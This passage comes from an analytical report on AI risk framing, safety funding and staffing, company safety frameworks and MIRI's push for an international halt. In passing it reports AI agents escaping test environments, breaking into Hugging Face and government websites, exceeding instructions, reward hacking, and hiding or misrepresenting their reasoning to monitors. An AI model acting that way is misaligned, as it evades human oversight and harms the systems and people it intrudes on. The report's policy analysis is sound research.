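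Campaigners have used misalignment stories to call for more outside control. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that reacted to messages moment by moment. A message that worked with conservative and liberal men and women began with present harms such as lost jobs, then described an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, hacked others and practiced deception. It used these examples to argue for safety guardrails. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, in which 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems and 84% wanted Congress to make sure that someone addresses the risk of losing control of AI. Support for binding oversight ranged from 59% to 78% depending on how the question described it.

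These results show that many people see no conflict between fearing AI and supporting regulation of the companies that build it. They can't show that the fear caused the support, because focus groups and polls have no comparison group that heard a different explanation. The institute also campaigns for AI regulation, which may have influenced its choice of questions. Other messages may work better. *UK Compass*, a British message test from 2026, found that only one of its frames appealed to both Green and Reform voters, who are far apart politically. That frame presented AI regulation as a way to limit billionaires' power over technology.

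### The missing experiment

The PyPI incident would suit a direct test of the critique. One group would read that the model was at fault, another that the company was, and a third would read only the events. Anthropic has accepted both explanations, so researchers would not have to invent either one. They would need to keep the damage and the tone the same in each version, because a scarier version might raise support for every remedy.

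Participants would then rank remedies, including more alignment research inside the company, the same research in a public laboratory, a licensing requirement, liability for damage and a halt to training. They would rank the remedies rather than rate them because people readily approve of almost any safety measure. Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents rated even the less popular options above the middle of the scale. Including the public laboratory would let researchers distinguish a preference for technical work from a preference for leaving that work to the company.

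No published experiment appears to have tested whether framing AI risk as misalignment changes the remedies people support. The closest model comes from trade politics. *Framing Layoffs* (Brutger and Guisinger, 2021) described the same factory closings to almost 6,000 people but gave different causes, such as foreign competition or costly government policies. The stated cause changed whom people blamed and how they felt about trade policy, but not their support for programs to help the workers. The framing of AI risk might likewise affect support for some remedies but not others. A Cornell University experiment registered as *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* has a planned sample of 1,500 people, but its registry entry gives no results.

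The test would also have to be large. Suppose half the people in one group ranked outside control first, and the other framing changed that share by three percentage points, about the size of the government-over-company gap that Lundgren and Tallberg found. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need roughly 4,400 people in each group to detect the difference reliably. With 250 in each, the number planned for the main groups at Cornell, they could reliably detect only a shift of at least 12 or 13 points.

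### From the public to officials and funders

Even a clear result from the public might not apply to legislators, who hear from lobbyists, party leaders and expert staff and meet the same arguments many times. Lundgren and Tallberg found that respondents with high incomes, advanced education and professional or managerial jobs cared less than others about putting safety before innovation, but more strongly favored government over company control. Those respondents were not policymakers, and research on policymakers is scarce. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found only one earlier study of American policymakers' opinions on AI, a survey of 690 local officials.

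Public opinion also has less influence when people care little about an issue. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that people usually care little about AI, which leaves policy mostly to elites and institutions. They had 1,063 Americans compare 18 messages and pick those most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. If the paper is right, catastrophic framings affect policy less by motivating voters than by persuading a few officials, whom these experiments did not study.

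The same difficulty applies to funders. A foundation officer comparing grant proposals has usually read far more about misalignment than a survey participant, so one more article is unlikely to change which one they fund. Years of working with people who all describe the problem the same way could have a larger effect, but a half-hour experiment can't detect it, so grant and hiring records are a better place to look.

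## Where do the money and staff for AI safety go?

The critics also claim that the misalignment framing sends money and staff to research inside AI companies. The available records only partly support the claim that resources go there, whatever the reason. Companies produce the most-cited safety research, but leading universities publish more safety papers, and the largest philanthropic funder now gives its biggest grants to organizations outside the companies.

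### Counting safety staff

An informal count posted online in September 2025 listed about 600 people working full-time on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. Its compiler searched for relevant organizations and estimated the staff of each after visiting its website. The technical list had 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, together about 14% of the technical total. The same person had estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical workers in 2022. If both estimates are roughly right, non-technical work grew from a quarter of the field to nearly half in three years. That growth is hard to reconcile with the idea that worry about misalignment crowds out policy work.

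The count leaves out academics who study safety without belonging to a safety organization, and it includes broad research institutes where only some of the staff work on advanced AI. Its company figures also look far too low beside those in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), a later estimate that Olson called rough. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, she found about 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. About 200 of them were at OpenAI, where the earlier count had 15 technical staff.

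Growth in a few months can't explain a gap that large, so the two counts must use different definitions of safety work. Using Olson's number in place of the earlier company figures would raise the companies' share of technical safety staff from about 14% to about 40%. In both counts, safety staff are a small part of the companies' workforce, about 3.4% by Olson's estimate. Even if the misalignment framing favors safety research inside companies, it has not made that research a large part of what they do.

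Another way to measure a company's priorities is to look at how it uses its computing power. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposed publishing these figures, arguing that the public needs to know how companies divide their computing resources. Anthropic estimated that safety work used 6% of its AI research computing in the week of July 13 to 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The figure covers only computing for research and development, and Anthropic decided what counted as safety. It is also a poor guide to spending on salaries, since some safety work needs many people and few chips.

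### What the companies publish

Publications show more about what kind of safety research companies do. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, collected safety papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024. They searched the companies' websites and a large preprint server, read titles and abstracts, and assigned each of 80 papers to one category.

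| Research area | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 | 39% |
| Interpretability: working out what happens inside a model | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 | 13% |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% |
| Honesty | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 | 3% |
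| Deliberately built examples of misalignment | 1 | 1% |
| Interactions between AI systems | 0 | 0% |
| Control of models that may be misaligned | 0 | 0% |

This distribution fits poorly with the critics' argument. Only 7 of the 80 papers cover the areas most directly concerned with a model's bad dispositions: power-seeking, honesty, deliberately built examples of misalignment, and control. One would expect more if fear of misaligned models had set the companies' agenda. The largest category is training on human feedback, which researchers first developed as a safety technique but which also makes chatbots more helpful to paying customers.

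Delaney and colleagues suggest that companies have reasons to avoid some of the neglected areas. Building a deceptive model on purpose could alarm the public, give regulators evidence that new rules are needed, and make a company look negligent if it later released a product with the same fault. These predictions are based on companies' incentives, and there are exceptions. Anthropic's researchers pioneered building misaligned models for study, and its 2026 experiment with 80 flawed training exercises is an example. The survey ends in mid-2024 and leaves out anything the companies didn't make public. It deliberately excluded policy research and fixes for models already in use, so it can't show whether companies neglect those subjects.

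The overlap between safety and usefulness has led to accusations of "safetywashing", or presenting ordinary improvements in AI as progress on safety. To test for this, Ren and colleagues (2024) gave each of many models a single capability score based on its results on general tests, then checked how closely results on each safety benchmark tracked that score. Many tracked it closely. A company could therefore raise its safety results on such a benchmark by building a stronger model, which it would have done anyway.

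A more capable model may really make fewer dangerous mistakes, so a high correlation between capability and a safety benchmark doesn't prove that the improvement is fake. But it does make the benchmark a poor reason to credit a company's safety team or to give that team more money. The test also describes the models and benchmarks of its time, and good conduct doesn't always improve with capability. In the 2026 incidents, Claude Mythos 5 was harder to deter than the weaker Claude Opus 4.7.

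*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) is a larger study that compares companies with universities. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, produced by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With help from a language model, the researchers identified 1,178 of these papers as work on safety and reliability and sorted them into eight topics. For most comparisons they divided the credit for each paper by authorship, so a company whose staff wrote half of a paper was credited with half a paper and half its citations.

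The six universities published 795 of the safety papers and the companies published 383, but the companies' papers had more influence. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for safety work than any of the universities. Most of that influence came from research on alignment and testing, which mainly concern a model before release. Research on ethics and bias was much more prominent at the universities.

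Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words related to risks in actual use, such as medical settings, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. These words appeared in only 4% of the companies' generative AI papers, but also in only 6% of the universities', although universities have no products to protect. The search was crude because it counted papers that mentioned hospitals or clinicians whether or not they were about safety, and only about a quarter of the medical papers were. When the researchers had AI models review the papers on testing, they found that between 15% and 35% dealt substantially with models in use, with little difference between companies and universities.

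The study blames these gaps on commercial incentives and a philosophy of existential risk in which "the model itself is the source of risk". It comes closer than most work to stating the critics' second claim. For example, it argues that companies have begun to treat bias as a matter of a model's personality, rather than as a statistical problem to measure in practice, as they used to. But the study does not separate the effect of the philosophy from that of commercial incentives. Comparing companies with the universities in the study would not cleanly separate them either, because the study says the same philosophy spread to research centers at Berkeley and Stanford.

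### The largest outside funder

Most philanthropic money for AI safety comes from Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, have supplied most of its funds. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it expects to exceed $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026. Its giving to all causes in 2025, including global health and farm animal welfare, was just over $1 billion (Berger, 2026, *2025 Letter from the CEO*).

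The largest grants fund technical research outside the frontier developers. They include $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory. Redwood is known for research on control, or ways to stop a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned. Control was one of the two areas in which Delaney and colleagues found no company papers. So a research program that starts from misalignment developed outside the companies, with a donor's money.

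Coefficient Giving also funds policy work. A call for proposals that closed in January 2026 covered regulation, legal liability, international agreements, the governance of computing power and companies' own safety policies, according to the grants directory Granted AI. *Request for Proposals*, a notice of the same call, puts a typical grant at $200,000 to $2 million a year. The grant to Resolution is far larger, but it is the largest technical grant rather than a typical one, and policy groups don't need to buy chips. Coefficient Giving's annual totals don't show how much goes to policy, so they don't show whether it favors technical work.

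Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, an invitation to people who want to found AI safety organizations, describes a need for institutions outside the AI companies. It compares AI with aviation, medicine and finance, which have certification authorities, accident investigators, trial regulators and independent auditors. Until recently, AI had nothing similar. Coefficient Giving particularly hopes to attract founders from the staff of frontier AI companies, which would move people out of those companies, whereas the critics describe people moving into them.

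The ties between funders and companies give critics better evidence. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) describes a community whose members share web forums, career advice, prize competitions and sources of money, and go on to work in technology companies, universities and policy groups. People in such a community can come to agree on which problems matter without any company telling them to. But the same network could spread support for regulation as easily as support for company research, so its existence doesn't show which remedy its members favor.

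The financial ties are also growing. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* calls Coefficient Giving a favorite of Anthropic executives and expects it to be one of the main channels for new donations from AI fortunes. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood and METR to investigate. Redwood was relying on a grant of about $36.6 million from Coefficient Giving, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. The article argues that if future grants come from shares in Anthropic and OpenAI, a fall in the value of those companies would also cut the budget for examining them.

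Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, denies that his organization is an arm of Anthropic. He argues that philanthropy can act faster than government, and says of AI companies that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves". A donor with AI shares could fund a harsh investigation, but the company would decide whether to give the investigators access, so the grants don't constrain it from outside.

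### Other reasons to work inside a company

Even where safety research is concentrated in companies, the misalignment framing may not be the cause. In Strauss and colleagues' figures for all generative AI research, most of which had nothing to do with safety, the five companies wrote fewer than half as many papers as the six universities but received about 60% of the two groups' combined citations. Companies therefore dominate the field's most influential work in general, and only the extra concentration in safety needs a separate explanation. There is some extra concentration, since 16% of the companies' papers concerned safety, compared with 12% of the universities'.

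One alternative explanation is access to models, which outsiders get only with a company's permission. But access can't explain everything. Interpretability research made up a quarter of the companies' safety papers, even though, according to Delaney and colleagues, it doesn't require the largest models and suits universities well.

Computing costs and pay matter too. According to Fortune (2025), some top OpenAI researchers can earn more than $10 million a year, and the company reportedly offered bonuses of over $2 million, plus $20 million or more in shares, to keep people from joining a rival. Few universities or charities could match that. Coefficient Giving evidently sees computing costs and pay as obstacles, since it encourages the groups it funds to ask for larger computing budgets and higher salaries.

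Commercial value best explains what companies publish, because it accounts for both which topics they choose and where people work. It may also work together with the framing. A company has reason to improve its product whatever anyone says about risk, but calling that work alignment research can also earn it a reputation for safety. The framing would then change how much credit a company gets more than it changes the research.

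Researchers could separate these explanations by looking for cases in which one factor changes and the others don't. They could check grant files to see whether funders chose a company because they thought the danger lay in the model or because the company had the necessary chips. They could also compare alignment research with work on the privacy and security of AI systems, which needs similar access and has commercial value but doesn't depend on the idea that a model has bad goals. If privacy and security work is just as concentrated in companies, the framing explains little of the concentration.

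The surge in grants during 2026 may be the best test of why alignment researchers stay at AI companies. Organizations such as Resolution and Redwood can now offer them more computing power and better pay without asking them to think differently about the risk. If many researchers leave the companies for these jobs, then pay and computing power probably kept them there. If they stay even when an outside group can match the pay, computing power and access to models, critics would have a stronger case that researchers stay because of how they understand the problem.

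## Do companies' own safety commitments hold when they become costly?

Alignment researchers inside a company can do little about a dangerous model if their employer is free to release it anyway. A safety framework is meant to limit that freedom by committing the company in advance. Such commitments are easy to keep while models are weak, but in 2026 they became hard to keep for both Anthropic and OpenAI.

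### How a safety framework works

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It sets two thresholds for each. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model with "Critical" capability could open new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must also have safeguards while developing it.

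Suppose a new OpenAI model is good at breaking into computer systems. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, staff run automated tests, experts look more closely, and the company writes a report on whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, another report describes the safeguards and the evidence that they work. A group of internal safety leaders reviews both reports and recommends release, more testing or stronger protection. OpenAI's executives make the final decision and can reject the group's advice. A committee of the board oversees the executives, but no outside authority takes part.

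Misalignment plays a smaller role in this framework than one might expect. OpenAI listed deliberately underperforming on tests, undermining safeguards and long-range autonomy as "research categories", areas where it was still working out what the threats were and how to test for them.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July 8 sets a separate threshold for misalignment. A model reaches it when people rely on it heavily, it has wide access to sensitive assets, and it can act independently and covertly enough to plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. The other thresholds cover help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with new ones, and AI that could replace the company's whole research staff or double the pace of AI progress.

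For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do. On misalignment, it thinks every frontier developer should make a strong argument that its systems won't commit such sabotage. Anthropic itself plans to describe its models' behavior, its monitoring and the overall risk in its published Risk Reports. It expects to meet the standard it recommends for the industry but doesn't guarantee that it will.

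Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Its own experts draft the report, and colleagues critique it. The chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to proceed with development or release. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body in the company's structure. If the decision rests largely on the argument that rivals' models pose similar dangers anyway, the board and the trust must both approve it.

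Outside review is required only when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the report's conclusions. The trust can also ask for a review. The chief executive and the scaling officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published its first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, promising not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. Under the 2025 version, the company could deploy or even store a model if the model's capabilities were well short of the next threshold or stronger safeguards were already in place.

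The early lapses were small. In October 2024, Anthropic found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and had run others without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, according to its log of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). It judged the risk minimal. Its new policy lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six because the shorter deadline had led to rushed work. The change may have been sensible, but the company relaxed a deadline after missing it.

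On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It acknowledged that confidently ruling out a crossing was increasingly difficult and took more subjective judgment than it liked. Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to identify the most immediate misalignment risks and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway.

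Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy and dropped the unilateral promise. It said it was responding to a collective action problem, in which no developer can make the world safe by acting alone. It argued that if one company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic granted that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

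The commitments to delay that remain depend on what competitors do:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model past the automated-research threshold, and clear evidence shows that no rival is close | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
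| Strong evidence shows that every rival with such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed the rivals' protections, with delays if necessary |
| A rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic does not promise in any of these to delay in a close race where one competitor is careless, which is the case that worries it most. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, and in April it clarified that it remains free to pause. But it always had that freedom, and the old policy was valuable because it bound the company to pause.

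Anthropic's argument is serious, because a pause by one company could give the lead to a worse company. However, the argument holds only if the good Anthropic does by staying at the frontier outweighs the danger its own models add. Anthropic judges this itself, and it has a financial interest in deciding that it does. Competition was also already apparent in 2023, when the company made the promise without this condition.

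### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

OpenAI has the opposite default: its requirements apply unless another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, in which case OpenAI "may adjust" them. It would first have to confirm that the risks had actually changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that this clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it.

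As written, OpenAI's clause is stricter than Anthropic's current policy, because OpenAI has to give a public reason for lowering its standards. But OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the conditions for doing so, and a single careless competitor is enough for it to consider lowering them.

### The slowdowns of August and September

OpenAI's framework faced a test in August 2026. The company said it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had Critical cyber capability, and it slowed work on the model, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited this finding and the July break-in at Hugging Face as signs of growing risk.

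Liu (2026) gives the fullest account of the costs in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Liu reported that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) for two weeks on its newest models intended for release, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. A new monitoring system was meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity, using about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

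OpenAI was under financial pressure not to delay. Liu also reported that the company's revenue had grown 18% from the first quarter to the second, to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Some investors were disappointed that it was falling behind Anthropic.

OpenAI slowed down again in September. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the company had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without authorization. A week later, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at finishing tasks. The company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" once OpenAI weighed that persistence against unauthorized behavior.

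These delays are the best evidence that a company will sometimes accept a setback to keep its commitments, but they were short, and outsiders could not check the reasons for them. Liu quoted online commenters, some of whom suspected marketing, while others wondered whether a safety pause could disguise a training run that was going badly. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. The company was therefore revising the document just as a model approached one of its limits.

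### Doubts among the staff

Mills (2026) reported in the November Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates described models that were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some models reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote misleading accounts of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Researchers and other employees also told Axios they feared executives would put profit before safety.

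OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and pointed out that it had delayed pre-training of a recent model to improve security. The sources were anonymous, and the report doesn't show what share of employees agreed with them, but it does show that people with inside knowledge doubted the commitments would hold.

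One idea under discussion was to keep the most powerful models inside the companies and sell only products built with them. This would be an extreme version of what the critics fear, since worry about misaligned models would leave those models entirely under their makers' control, where outsiders can see the least. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

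### A proposal for common limits

On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that several companies share limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for these limits to evolve and for developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). They also argued that even a perfectly aligned AI might be uncontrollable if it were far beyond human understanding. On that view, successful alignment research would not be enough to justify building such an AI.

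Their suggestion to use perplexity as the yardstick came from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. During pre-training, a model learns to predict the next fragment of a text. If it gives probability *p* to the fragment that comes next, its loss on that fragment is −log *p*. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss. A perplexity of eight means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely fragments. Stronger models have lower perplexity, so a developer might promise not to train a model below a certain perplexity until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

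Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures, which companies rarely share, and offered to work on common measures. But he argued that loss misses much of what makes a model capable because it ignores reinforcement learning after pre-training. He also thought loss was easy to game and that limiting it would push companies toward more reinforcement learning. That last drawback is especially awkward because Mills describes reinforcement learning as one source of the trouble, and more capable models get better at reward hacking.

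Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education technology, more bluntly called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits, in a commentary that shares its title with OpenAI's essay, *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026). That would be too harsh if companies agreed on figures and let outsiders check them, but so far they have done neither. An agreement among competitors would also have to comply with antitrust law.

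### The case for and against self-governance

Speed is the main advantage of self-governance. OpenAI stopped some of its training within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in, without waiting for a hearing or a new law. Companies also know their models best. When Anthropic revised its policy in 2024, it explained that its most accurate tests changed too often for its own board to approve them in advance. A legislature would be even slower. Company frameworks can also serve as drafts for legislation, and some states now require large developers to publish them.

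Anthropic writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether the arguments are good enough, so it doesn't present self-governance as a permanent answer.

Competition is one reason to doubt that companies will keep costly commitments, and Anthropic gave it as the reason for dropping its promise to pause. Companies can also rewrite their promises. Anthropic's policy went through nine versions in less than three years. Some changes strengthened oversight, such as the trust's new power in April 2026 to request outside reviews. Others narrowed it. Since July, for example, Anthropic has had to show fully unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance.

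Outsiders cannot enforce the policies either. Anthropic commissions a third-party review about once a year, but it covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were safe. Even reviewers with generous access need the company's consent to publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers could not check most of the evidence behind them.

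### Framing or competition?

The February rewrite removed the unilateral promise to pause for both misalignment and misuse. If the misalignment framing had weakened these commitments, the promise about misuse would probably have survived. Anthropic attributed the change to incentives among developers, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe would call a structural explanation, and which applies wherever the danger comes from.

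Anthropic still promises that, whatever its rivals do, it will maintain or improve its existing protections against one kind of misuse, people seeking help with known biological and chemical weapons. On misalignment, it mainly promises to report. Cost could explain why the misuse promise is firmer, because Anthropic already pays for those protections and can't know what a future misaligned model would require. Another possible explanation is that nobody yet knows how to prove that a very capable model is safe. Either explanation could hold even if framing AI risk as misalignment changed nobody's mind about remedies.

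Evidence of misalignment seems to have made OpenAI more cautious. Its models' unauthorized behavior gave it a reason to delay a product despite financial pressure to move quickly. But OpenAI set the standard, judged that the model had not met it, and will decide when a later model does. That fits the critics' claim that developers decide when a problem counts as fixed, though OpenAI would have had the same power over a problem described as misuse.

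Both companies have also asked for outside limits. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for government action to help pace frontier development, alongside collective action by the companies, and promised concrete proposals soon. Such requests are evidence that concern about misalignment doesn't lead only to in-house fixes. But a company risks little by making them until a government drafts a rule that would bind it.

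These commitments would face a harder test if a competitor released a model as powerful as one that OpenAI or Anthropic was holding back. Under their current policies, OpenAI could then consider lowering its requirements, and Anthropic might have no commitment to delay. Some of the insiders who spoke to Axios think the companies should stop training new models now.

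## Why did some alignment researchers turn to campaigning for a halt?

Halting AI development was a serious proposal well before the incidents of 2026. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, made it a central aim in 2024. MIRI had worked on alignment for longer than almost anyone, and few organizations described the danger so purely in terms of a machine's goals. If describing the danger that way leads to technical fixes, one would expect MIRI to have kept asking for more research.

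### From mathematics to politics

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute. Its technical program used mathematics to study how a highly intelligent machine would reason, without building one. One problem was how to keep a machine from interfering with its off switch. A machine that gets credit only for finishing a task has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't finish once it is off. If the designers also give it credit for being off, it may have a reason to get itself switched off. MIRI's researchers analyzed the problem in a 2015 paper and found no fully satisfactory design.

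By the end of 2020, MIRI's leaders thought that the main research program they had started in 2017 had largely failed. In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI judged it "very unlikely" that the alignment field as a whole, including the work inside AI companies, would progress fast enough to prevent human extinction.

MIRI changed course partly because it was pessimistic about the science. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) says it had also become relatively more hopeful that governments could agree to stop frontier development for a very long time. The release of ChatGPT had made people in many circles willing to discuss extinction, which MIRI had not expected. MIRI kept supporting some technical research but made public communication and policy its top priority. In May, *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) stated the objective as convincing major powers to shut down frontier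 AI development worldwide.

The best-known product of this strategy is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestselling book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published in September 2025. A first-anniversary post of the same title (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) lists admirers as different as the actor Whoopi Goldberg, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. Members of Congress asked what legislation would help. In response, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* says that MIRI's staff are not policy experts and had more to offer on measures that would address the core problem than on ones that would pass easily.

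### The reasoning behind a halt

*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's argument in five claims. The first is that AI won't stop improving when it reaches human ability. Computers that learn to do a task usually end up doing it much better than people. In the board game Go, for example, programs went from losing to the weakest professionals to beating the strongest within a year. The likely result is superintelligence, AI that substantially surpasses humans in every capacity, including scientific and military ones.

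The next two claims concern misalignment. A superintelligent system would very likely pursue goals, because an AI that can carry out long, difficult projects has to steer toward outcomes. Those goals would very likely be wrong, because current training methods reward behavior without giving engineers a reliable way to choose which goals the system ends up with. The fourth claim is that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal. It could outmaneuver people who tried to stop it, and they would not get a second attempt.

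MIRI calls for a policy response rather than far more alignment research at companies because it doubts that the research can succeed in time. Its fifth claim is that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can still prevent catastrophe. The response has to come from governments because, as MIRI's *Summary* (2026) puts it, the danger arises if "anyone, anywhere" builds superintelligence with present methods, so a careful company can't protect the world either by stopping alone or by carrying on.

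When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February, it started from a similar premise and concluded that it should stay at the frontier. The two organizations agree that one developer acting alone cannot solve the problem, but disagree on whether research at the frontier can make superintelligence safe enough and whether governments could realistically stop everyone.

MIRI's argument depends mostly on its third claim, and the evidence on that claim from existing models is mixed. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's replica of the PyPI incident, but they had also recognized that it was a simulation. MIRI's argument is about a far more capable system, and neither fact shows what such a system would do.

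### What the draft agreement would ban

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) turned MIRI's demand into a text that governments could negotiate. The United States and China would lead a coalition to halt dangerous advances while leaving people free to use current AI applications. The halt would last until development could continue without risks such as extinction, geopolitical instability and misuse.

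The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations and allow those between 10^22 and 10^24 under monitoring. Anyone who owned advanced chips equivalent to more than about 16 Nvidia H100s would have to keep them in declared facilities. A technical body created by the agreement would track the chips and check how they were being used, and member states would also use their own intelligence services. AI companies would no longer judge whether their models were safe enough to build.

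The draft also restricts research, because a better training method could produce a dangerous model with less computing power than the limit allows. Governments would prohibit work that advances toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. This is more intrusive than limiting chips, which inspectors can count in a building. Inspectors would need interviews, documents and whistleblowers to learn what researchers are thinking about. A study meant to make models easier to understand might also reveal how to make them more efficient, and someone would have to decide whether to allow it.

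Scher and colleagues believe their proposal would have been technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments had adopted it when it was written. They concede that AI progress could weaken it and that the political will to adopt it does not yet exist. Both concessions matter more a year later, because every improvement in training methods lowers the computing power a dangerous model needs.

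Countries that refuse to join are a further difficulty. Abecassis, who helped write the draft, compares the coalition to historical alliances in which former enemies defended themselves against an urgent common threat. Yudkowsky had been more explicit in a 2023 article in *Time*, writing that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. The threat of force may be justified if extinction is otherwise likely. But a government could misread a rival's intentions or its data centers, and an attack on a nuclear power could itself cause a catastrophe. The agreement would then have added a structural risk of the kind Zwetsloot and Dafoe described.

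### The letter and the statement

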